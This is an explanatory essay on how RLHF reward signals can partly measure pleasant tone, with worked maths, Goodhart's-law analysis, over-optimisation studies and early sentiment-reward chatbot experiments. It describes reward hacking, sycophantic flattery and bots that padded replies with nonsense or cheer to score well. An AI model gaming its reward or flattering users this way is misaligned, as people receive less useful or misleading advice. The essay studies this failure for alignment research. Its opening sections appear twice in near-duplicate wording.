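# Reward signals for language models: helpfulness versus pleasant tone

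## How a language model is trained on a reward, and how tone enters it

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. After its first training, on web text, the network can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant with further rounds of training, many of which use a reward signal. This is a number assigned to each answer, and training adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. The number is supposed to measure helpfulness, or how far an answer advances the user's goal. It is often derived from judgements of which of two answers is better, and people who judge answers react to manner as well as content. The number may therefore partly measure how pleasant an answer sounds. In that case, training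 on it makes answers more pleasant whether or not they become more useful.

Suppose a user asks why the leaves of a pot plant are turning yellow. One possible reply is "How lovely that you care so much about your plant! Yellow leaves happen to everyone. With a little love I'm sure it will bounce back!" Another is "Two likely causes are overwatering and a lack of nitrogen. If the soil is still wet a knuckle deep several days after you water, water less often. If the soil is fine and the oldest leaves yellow first, feed the plant and see whether new leaves come in green." The second reply has no warmth, but it gives the user two causes to check, and the first gives none.

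### The training pipeline

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later work treats as standard. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This version is no longer current, but it shows the parts of the procedure clearly.

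Training began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the network learned to imitate them token by token. This stage uses no reward signal, but tone still enters, because a network that imitates chirpy answers will write chirpy answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the behaviourist approach, which copies good behaviour without any account of what makes it good. RLHF tries to infer the objective behind the behaviour and then train on that.

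The inference requires preference data. For each of some 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues showed a labeller four to nine answers and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Most people can tell a good answer about yellow leaves from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as a core reason why preference data works.

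From the pairs the developers fit a reward model. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the winners tend to get higher numbers than the losers. The fitting rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a hidden strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and the formula becomes

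P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give A an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 in A's favor means that A wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes no predictions, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by one point.

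The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about people. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that RLHF first assumes a user's objective can be expressed as a numerical score, and that Bradley–Terry is one way to model how that score affects what people choose.

Reinforcement learning can start once the reward model is trained. The language model under training, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts for this stage, so the reward model's scores entirely replaced human labellers' judgments.

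The policy could drift a long way in pursuit of score, into text that the reward model has never seen and scores badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. The quantity that they maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two agree and grows fast when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Lambert shows that the best possible policy under this objective gives each answer its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β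 therefore weakens the reward's influence and preserves more of the starting model's habits, including its tone.

Best-of-n sampling is another way to use a reward model, and it takes less compute than training the policy. The model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Lambert (2024) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics* that this is a sampling technique and does not change the underlying model. Rejection sampling, a related method, does change it. Developers collect the top-scoring answers (typically out of 10 to 30 or more per prompt) and fine-tune the model to imitate them.

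Training recipes have grown since 2022. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, so any preferences about tone in the pairs still reach the policy. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024 that Lambert helped to write, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with answers that a program can check. Training for reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 shifted much more of the effort to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But R1's last stage still included reward models of general preference, and Lambert describes preference training as the part of the process that is largely about style.

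### What a preference label leaves out

Three raters might compare the two plant replies and choose for different reasons. One picks the plain reply because of the finger test, another picks the cheerful one because it is kind, and a third picks the cheerful one because it is shorter. The dataset gains three rows, each recording a winner and a loser but not the reason for the choice, and usually not the strength of the preference either. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's early work on its Claude models had raters use an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", then reduced the result to a binary label for training. The chosen reply is also only the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

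Take four replies to the plant question, with and without a diagnosis, each in a plain and a cheerful version. Suppose, for illustration, that the score fitted across many raters adds 1.5 points for a diagnosis and 0.5 for cheerfulness. The plain reply without a diagnosis scores 0, the cheerful one without a diagnosis 0.5, the plain diagnosis 1.5 and the cheerful diagnosis 2. The reward model therefore rewards cheerfulness by itself, a third as much as a diagnosis, even though the ranking looks reasonable. The plain diagnosis still beats the cheerful reply without one by one point, which means it wins 73% of the time.

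If raters had compared only the plain diagnosis with the cheerful empty reply, nobody could work out how much the diagnosis and the cheer each added to the reward. A one-point gap could mean that the diagnosis is worth 1.5 and the cheer 0.5, or that the diagnosis is worth 1 and the cheer nothing. Separating the two requires other pairs, in which the replies give the same information in different tones.

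The formula for the best policy shows how training amplifies the difference between the invented scores. If the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two replies that contain a diagnosis, training to the optimum makes the cheerful version e^(0.5/β) times as likely as the plain one. That is about 2.7 times for β = 0.5 and about 148 times for β = 0.1. At the lower β, a mild preference among the raters leads the policy to choose the cheerful version almost every time. The KL penalty slows this shift, but it slows the shift towards diagnoses in the same way, because it applies regardless of which part of the score is causing the change.

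In this example, a diagnosis still raises the reward more than a cheerful tone does, so training would improve the answers, provided the policy can produce a diagnosis. If a model writes sixteen replies and none contains a diagnosis, best-of-n sampling selects the most cheerful one. With enough optimisation, a score like this may keep rising while the replies become less useful, which is called over-optimisation.

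A real reward score combines far more than helpfulness and tone into a single number. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison.

I doubt that averaging ratings from more raters would, on its own, remove the effect of tone.

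## How a language model is trained on a reward, and how tone enters it

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. After its first training on web text, the model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant with further rounds of training. In many of these rounds, they use a reward signal, which is a number assigned to each answer, and adjust the model to raise it. They intend the number to measure helpfulness, meaning how far an answer advances what the user is trying to do. It often comes from judgements of which of two answers is better, and people who judge answers react to style as well as content. The number may therefore partly measure how pleasant an answer sounds, in which case training on it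 makes answers more pleasant whether or not they become more useful.

Suppose a user asks why the leaves of a potted plant are turning yellow. One reply might be, "How lovely that you care so much about your plant! Yellow leaves happen to everyone. With a little love I'm sure it will bounce back!" Another might be, "Overwatering and lack of nitrogen are two likely causes. If the soil is still wet a knuckle deep several days after you water, water less often. If the soil is fine and the oldest leaves yellow first, feed the plant and see whether new leaves come in green." Only the second reply, which has no warmth, gives the user likely causes and a way to check each.

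### The training pipeline

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later work treats as standard. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The method is now dated, but it shows the parts of the procedure clearly.

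Training began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the network learned to imitate them token by token. This stage has no reward signal, but tone still enters, because a network that imitates cheerful answers will write cheerful answers. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this the behaviourist approach, which copies good behaviour without any account of what makes it good. RLHF tries to infer the objective behind the behaviour and train on it.

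The inference needs preference data. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues asked a labeller to rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Most people can tell a good answer about yellow leaves from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives this as a core reason why preference data works.

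From the pairs the developers fit a reward model. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the winners tend to get higher numbers than the losers. The fitting rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a hidden strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and the formula becomes

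P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that each has an even chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 points and 95% for a gap of 3. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction because only the gap matters, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Training minimizes −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs, where r is the score. A pair that the model gets right by one point has a loss of 0.31, and a pair that it gets wrong by one point has a loss of 1.31.

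The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about people. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that RLHF first assumes that a user's objective can be expressed as a numerical score, and that Bradley–Terry is then one way to model how that score affects what people pick.

Reinforcement learning starts once the reward model is trained. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues did this with 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, so the reward model entirely replaced the human labellers at this stage.

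The policy could drift a long way in pursuit of score, into kinds of text that the reward model never met in training and scores inaccurately. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. The quantity that they maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of (probability under the policy / probability under the starting model). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective, in which the probability of each answer is its probability under the starting model multiplied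 by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. As β grows, the reward has less influence and the policy keeps more of the starting model's habits, including its tone.

Best-of-n sampling is another way to use a reward model, and it takes less compute. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Lambert (2024) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics* that this does not change the underlying model. Rejection sampling, a related method, does change it, because developers fine-tune the model to imitate the top-scoring answers out of 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

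Training recipes have grown since 2022. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, so any preferences about tone in the pairs still reach the policy. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024 that Lambert helped develop, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a small run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with answers that a program can check. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 put much more of the training effort into reinforcement learning with checkable answers. But R1's last stage also used reward models of general preference, and Lambert describes preference training as the part of the process that is largely about style.

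### What a preference label leaves out

Imagine three raters comparing the two plant replies. One picks the plain reply because it includes the finger test. Another picks the cheerful one because it is kind, and a third picks the cheerful one because it is shorter. The dataset gains three rows, each recording which reply was chosen and which was rejected, but not why. It usually omits the strength of the preference too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts that raters for Anthropic's early Claude models marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, which the developers reduced to a binary label for training. The chosen reply is also only the better of those on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

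Suppose that across many raters, the score fitted to such rows gives a reply 1.5 points for a diagnosis and 0.5 for cheerfulness (the numbers are invented). For the plant question, a plain reply with no diagnosis then scores 0, a cheerful reply with no diagnosis 0.5, a plain diagnosis 1.5 and a cheerful diagnosis 2. The plain diagnosis scores one point more than the cheerful reply with no diagnosis, so it wins 73% of the time. The reward model adds points for cheerfulness regardless of content, a third as many as for a diagnosis, even though its ranking of the four replies looks reasonable.

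If raters had only compared the plain diagnosis with the cheerful empty reply, nobody could work out how much the diagnosis and the cheer were each worth. A one-point gap would fit a diagnosis worth 1.5 and cheer worth 0.5, but it would fit a diagnosis worth 1 and cheer worth nothing equally well. Separating the two values requires other pairs, in which the tone changes and the information does not.

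Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two replies that contain a diagnosis. With the invented scores, the formula for the best policy makes the cheerful version e^(0.5/β) times as likely as the plain one, which is about 2.7 times for β = 0.5 and about 148 times for β = 0.1. When β is small, a mild preference among raters therefore becomes a very strong preference in the trained policy. The KL penalty limits this shift, but it limits the shift towards diagnoses in the same way, because it does not depend on whether tone or the diagnosis raised the score.

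In this example the score rewards a diagnosis more than a cheerful tone, so training would improve the answers, provided the model can produce a diagnosis. If it writes sixteen replies and none contains one, best-of-n sampling returns the most cheerful reply. If training optimises a score like this strongly enough, the score may keep rising while the replies become less useful, which engineers call over-optimisation.

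Real scores combine far more than two things into a single number. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison.

Hiring more raters would not necessarily remove tone's influence on the reward. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from about 72% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise that averages out over thousands of pairs, but a taste that most raters share remains, because fitting the reward model to their choices teaches it that taste.

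The labellers were also not the people who had asked the questions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a user wanted may differ from what a labeller took the prompt to mean. A labeller who rates advice about someone else's yellowing plant never learns whether the plant recovered. Judging the diagnosis takes some knowledge of plants, whereas the tone is obvious on a first reading. So tone may well count for more when content is hard to check, though agreement figures cannot show whether it does.

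Chaudhari and colleagues argue that raters compare so few of the possible answers that a reward model will give inaccurate scores to inputs outside its training data. If the better answers in the data happened to be the cheerful ones, the model might give higher scores to answers with exclamation marks, even when they have no other merit.

### Helpfulness, sentiment, tone and sycophancy

The helpfulness of an answer depends on whether it is correct, relevant, specific and complete enough to act on. "Pleasant" can refer to its sentiment, which is how positive or negative the wording is, or to its tone, which is its manner towards the user. These can vary separately. "I'm so sorry, the roots have rotted and this plant won't recover, but you can still take a cutting from the green stem" has a warm tone even though its sentiment is mostly negative. "Plant healthy. No action required." is positive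 but cold.

Sycophancy is different from warmth. Lambert defines it as agreeing too much with the user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at the cost of truthfulness. If the soil is sodden and the plant's owner mentions watering it every day because plants need water, a reply that only echoes this belief, such as "Correct. Continue daily watering.", is sycophantic but not warm. "You clearly look after this plant, and the daily watering is what's harming it" is warm and not sycophantic.

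A warm tone sometimes makes a reply more helpful. A user writes that her father died on Tuesday and that she can't get started on the speech she has to give at his funeral on Friday. A five-part outline that doesn't mention the death does what she asked, but she may still be unable to start. A reply that acknowledges the loss, asks for one memory of him and offers a possible first sentence will probably get her further, partly because of its tone. A reward signal that excluded tone altogether would not measure this part of the reply's helpfulness.

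Lambert illustrates style with a milder case, in which a user is panicking about a presentation the next day, and compares a blunt reply with a supportive one. The supportive reply also gives a more definite plan, which is to do one practice run now and then pick the one or two points that people should remember. A rater might prefer that reply for its sympathy or for its plan, and the label would be the same in both cases.

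In other cases an accurate answer has to be negative. Someone might plan a café with a rent of 6,000 a month and expect to sell only coffee, 40 cups a day at 4 each. That brings in 4,800 over thirty days, which is less than the rent even before ingredients and wages. A helpful reply must include this bad news, while a sycophantic one would praise the idea and omit the calculation. A reward for positive sentiment would lower the helpful reply's score, but a reward for warm tone need not, since bad news can be delivered kindly.

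### Where reward signals come from

The classic source of the reward signal is preference labels from paid raters, such as the roughly 40 contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired. Companies also collect reactions from their users, who click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers. Another language model can compare or score answers in place of a person, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. Both human and AI judges can work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that they apply one by one. In automatic checks, a program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or, in an example from Lambert's lecture, tests whether a reply followed an instruction to write only in lowercase. A cheerful tone does not raise the score on such a check, but the method works only for questions with checkable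 answers, which excludes tasks such as writing a funeral speech.

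## Why a reward that partly measures tone can lower usefulness

Best-of-n sampling is simple enough to work out on paper. Suppose a model writes sixteen replies to a prompt, each with a usefulness U and a pleasantness S. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a reply with U = 1 is one standard deviation more useful than the model's average reply. The correlation between them is ρ, which is positive if pleasanter replies tend to be more useful and negative if they tend to be less useful. The reward is R = aU + bS, and the user sees the reply with the highest R.

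If U and S are jointly normal, R follows a bell curve too, with variance a² + b² + 2abρ. The highest of sixteen draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply's reward is on average 1.77 × sqrt(a² + b² + 2abρ). To convert this into usefulness, multiply by the slope of the line that best predicts U from R. The slope is the covariance of U and R, which is a + bρ, divided by the variance of R. The result is

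expected gain in U = 1.77 × (a + bρ) / sqrt(a² + b² + 2abρ).

Swapping a and b gives the gain in pleasantness. A reward that measured usefulness alone would gain the full 1.77.

| Weight on usefulness (a) | Weight on pleasantness (b) | Correlation (ρ) | Change in usefulness | Change in pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | +0.51 | +1.69 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.40 | +1.69 |

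If usefulness and tone are uncorrelated and have equal weight in the reward, picking the highest-scoring reply delivers 71% of the possible gain in usefulness. Cutting the weight on usefulness to 0.3, while the weight on tone stays at 1, reduces this to 29%. With no correlation and any positive weight on usefulness, the chosen reply is still more useful on average than one picked at random, however much weight tone gets.

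In the last row the reward is the same, but more pleasant replies now tend to be less useful, and the user would do better with the model's first reply. The change in usefulness has the same sign as a + bρ, so at these weights it becomes negative once ρ falls below −0.3. Choosing from more replies then reduces usefulness further. The best of 1,000 scores 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which turns the −0.40 into −0.73.

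The correlation probably differs between prompts. It may well be positive for the bereaved daughter's funeral speech, and it may be negative for the café plan that loses money, since the useful reply has to contain bad news. Suppose ρ is +0.5 on half of all prompts and −0.5 on the other half, with a = 0.3 and b = 1. Usefulness then rises by 1.20 on the first half and falls by 0.40 on the second. The average change is +0.40, so a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement even though people with bad plans got worse advice.

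The same effect can occur when a model is trained against a reward with a KL penalty, as well as in best-of-n. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training with a penalty of strength β raises the average of any feature of an answer exactly when that feature covaries positively with e^(reward/β) across the starting model's answers. This holds whether or not the feature follows a bell curve. When the training is gentle, the condition reduces to positive covariance with the reward itself. For usefulness in the example above, that covariance is a + bρ. In the bell-curve case, the change in usefulness is (a + bρ)/β at any strength of training, and the last row with β = 0.5 gives −0.40 again.

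When the distributions aren't bell curves, the direction of the effect can reverse as training gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues note that a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the average. My formula rules this out because it assumes thin-tailed bell curves and the same correlation at every level of reward.

### How a good correlation fails under optimisation

The reward in the last row of the table has a correlation of −0.23 with usefulness before any selection. A developer who rated a few hundred existing answers for usefulness would probably notice the problem. A reward that passes this check and fails later is harder to catch.

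Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy. They define reward hacking as optimising that proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below the starting policy's level. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while everyone drives normally, but once the cars' policy optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes got worse than before. The same thing happened in their RLHF setting.

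The way a reward that partly measures tone can lower usefulness is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that call for different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy equals the goal plus noise. A high score then tends to reflect a lot of noise as well as high quality. The first two rows of the table are examples, with tone as the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 work on the theory of agents, treats it as apparently the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can be used to discount a high score. Discounting does correct the forecast of quality, but in the bell-curve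 model it reduces every score by the same factor, so the ranking is unchanged and the user still sees the same reply.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike those in which tone and usefulness were correlated. For example, ordinary replies to a question about yellow leaves may pair one friendly sentence with a careful diagnosis. Hardly any replies in the preference data will be friendly from beginning to end, so the reward model may never learn that the tenth friendly sentence is worth less than the first. A policy in training can write replies that are friendly throughout, and the reward model may score them highly.

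Causal Goodhart concerns why courtesy and accuracy were correlated in the first place. Perhaps careful writers tend to be both courteous and accurate. Picking the most courteous of sixteen existing replies would then tend to pick a careful one. But reinforcement learning can raise courtesy directly, by adding a kind opening to every reply, without improving accuracy. A reward that works well for best-of-n selection may therefore fail in training.

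In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Replies can get more effusive without such an agent, because training favours whatever scores well.

The amount of damage depends on how wrong the reward can be about rare answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, meaning how often very large errors occur. Over-optimising is more likely to be harmful when the tail is long.

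A proxy reward can rise without any improvement in the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal model on a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, and the features became more common in the answers, as intended. The true reward stayed near zero throughout. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

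Selecting too strongly on a proxy reward can leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact calculation for five possible outputs, two of which are rare and poor but have high proxy scores. Sampling from the starting distribution gives an average true reward of 0.31. Moderate selection on the proxy raises this to about 0.68, because at first it mostly removes other bad outputs. Stronger selection concentrates on one of the rare poor outputs, and the true reward falls towards 0.10. An effusive reply with no content could have the same effect if the starting model seldom writes one and the reward model overrates it.

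### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Their models are long out of date, but later work still uses their design. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as better. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

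They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.4 for sixteen samples and 3.2 for 60,000. The gold score fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (k − m × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (k − m × log d)

The constants k and m are fitted separately for each method, and the starting policy's gold score is set to zero. Roughly, k is the early rate of improvement and m is the rate at which that improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = k/(2m) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(k/m − 1) and returns to the starting level about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n =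 1,000, and it still held when they then tested it up to n = 60,000.

The bell-curve model can't produce a peak, because in it usefulness changes in proportion to the reward, however hard one selects. Gao and colleagues likewise note that with only regressional Goodhart and normal noise, the gold score in their data would keep rising with the proxy score. They attribute its decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models and more preference data reduced the decline. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy, and its effect resembled stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

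One of the paper's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). But among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model, the reward model that stands in for human judgment in their experiment, may differ from what people really want. Their curves show only the gap between the gold model and the proxy reward model used in training. For tone, I think the gap between the gold model and what people want matters more. If the people whose choices trained the gold model tended to prefer pleasant answers, a policy could become more pleasant and less useful while its gold score rose, and the experiment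 would count this as a success.

Later experiments confirm the basic pattern but mostly share this limit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best attainable gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory allows for random mistakes in the labels, but not for a taste that all the labels reflect.

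They also worked with fixed pools of sampled answers and did not train a policy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) did use reinforcement learning, with an expert model as the standard. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps, and again after every update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much less prone to over-optimisation, perhaps because written feedback, unlike a score, gives reasons.

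Changing the training method has not removed the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation degrades in a similar way, even though it has no separate reward model. Reward models that reason before they score an answer do better on validation tests, but the survey reports that this advantage often reverses once a policy trains against them. A reward model's good results on existing answers are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in training.

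### Tone as something users want

So far I have treated usefulness as the goal and pleasantness as an error. One could object that people like courtesy, that this preference is as real as any other, and that a reward that rises with courtesy is measuring what they want.

This is partly right, and the selection model can account for it. Suppose a user values an answer at U + 0.5S, so that a unit of pleasantness is worth half a unit of usefulness to her. In the last row of the table, selection lowered usefulness by 0.40 and raised pleasantness by 1.69. By her standard, selecting on the reward improved the answer by 0.45.

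But a reward with her own weights would have gained her 1.53, all of it in usefulness. The chosen replies would be no more pleasant than average, because at ρ = −0.5 her weight on pleasantness raises it by exactly as much as her weight on usefulness lowers it. A reward that gives tone too much weight can still badly serve someone who cares about tone. The objection justifies giving tone some weight but doesn't establish how much.

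The case for rewarding tone is strongest when two answers contain the same information. If a user prefers the warmer of two correct diagnoses of her plant, she loses nothing by getting it, and nobody else can overrule her preference. The case is also strong when tone is part of the task, as in a reply to a grieving daughter.

A user's preference for a reply is weaker evidence of what they want when they can't judge the content. A café owner asking about a lease may sincerely enjoy and prefer the reply that praises his plan, unaware that his rent exceeds his takings. He would presumably choose differently if he knew, so his click records a real reaction but is poor evidence of what he wants from the advice. Lambert notes that preference data can put too much weight on being supportive or confident, relative to being accurate or suitably uncertain.

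People can want warmth without accepting it as a substitute for usefulness. Most patients would like a kind doctor, but few would give up a correct diagnosis to get one. A reward of the form aU + bS, where U is usefulness and S is pleasantness of tone, allows that trade at a fixed rate, so enough pleasantness can always make up for missing content. A reward closer to what these patients want would count tone only when comparing answers that are already good enough.

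A user who finds the replies too cold can ask for a warmer tone, but she can't ask the model to correct a mistake she doesn't know about. I would therefore rather give tone too little weight in a reward signal than too much.

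## Early experiments that rewarded sentiment directly

A reward that measures only pleasantness is the extreme case of aU + bS, where a = 0. In 2019, two research groups trained language models on rewards close to this, one at MIT with chatbots and one at OpenAI with stories. Their models were tiny by current standards and could not have given much useful advice under any reward. But the rewards were simple enough that one can see which feature of the text each one increased and what got worse as a result.

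### Dull replies, 2016

Early dialogue researchers trained chatbots to imitate film subtitles, with no reward signal, and the chatbots tended to answer "I don't know" whatever the user typed. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, attribute this to the training data, in which such replies are common and fit almost any question. A model can therefore become bland through imitation alone, so blandness in a chatbot is not by itself evidence of a faulty reward.

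Their remedy was a three-part reward, which they applied while two simulated speakers talked to each other. A turn scored higher if a dull answer to it was unlikely (they listed eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea"), if it differed in meaning from the same speaker's previous turn, and if it fitted the conversation so far. Human judges compared five-turn conversations with those of an earlier model designed to avoid generic replies. They preferred the new model's conversations 72% of the time and the earlier model's 12%. For single replies, they preferred the new model only 40% of the time and the earlier one 36%.

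The reward still allowed uninformative replies and repetitive conversations. To the question "How old are you?" the trained model answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?", which keeps the conversation going but tells the user no more than "I'm 16" would. Two speakers could also ask each other's name and age in an endless loop, because the penalty for repetition covered only consecutive turns. Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

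### Rewarding the user's good mood, 2019

People rarely press rating buttons, so Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, took their rewards from what users typed. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They scored each reply mainly by what followed it: how positive the user's next message was, how many words it contained, how long the conversation lasted, and how often the letters "ha" appeared, as a sign of laughter. About 30% of the weight went to two features of the reply itself: whether it stayed close to the user's meaning and whether it asked a question, which had the largest weight of any single signal.

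Without a KL penalty, the bots asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to the maximum length, mostly with nonsense. With the penalty, they wrote plausible English and became polite and cheerful. One answered "hey, what's up?" by saying it was glad to see the user and "so happy that you're not alone".

The trained bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the model they had started from, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to rewards that did not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

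They also trained separate bots on one signal each and paid workers to rate them on five seven-point scales. The bot trained on the user's sentiment got the highest total, 15.4 out of 35, ahead of one trained to ask questions (14.7) and one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes (13.0). The user's sentiment may well have been the best signal, though the error margins of all eight bots overlap. The bot trained on laughter was the most supportive and cheerful. Raters gave it the second-highest score for empathy (3.2 out of 7) and the lowest for the relevance of its replies to the conversation (1.9). The margins are about half a point, so neither ranking is firm, but the scores are consistent with cheerfulness crowding out relevance.

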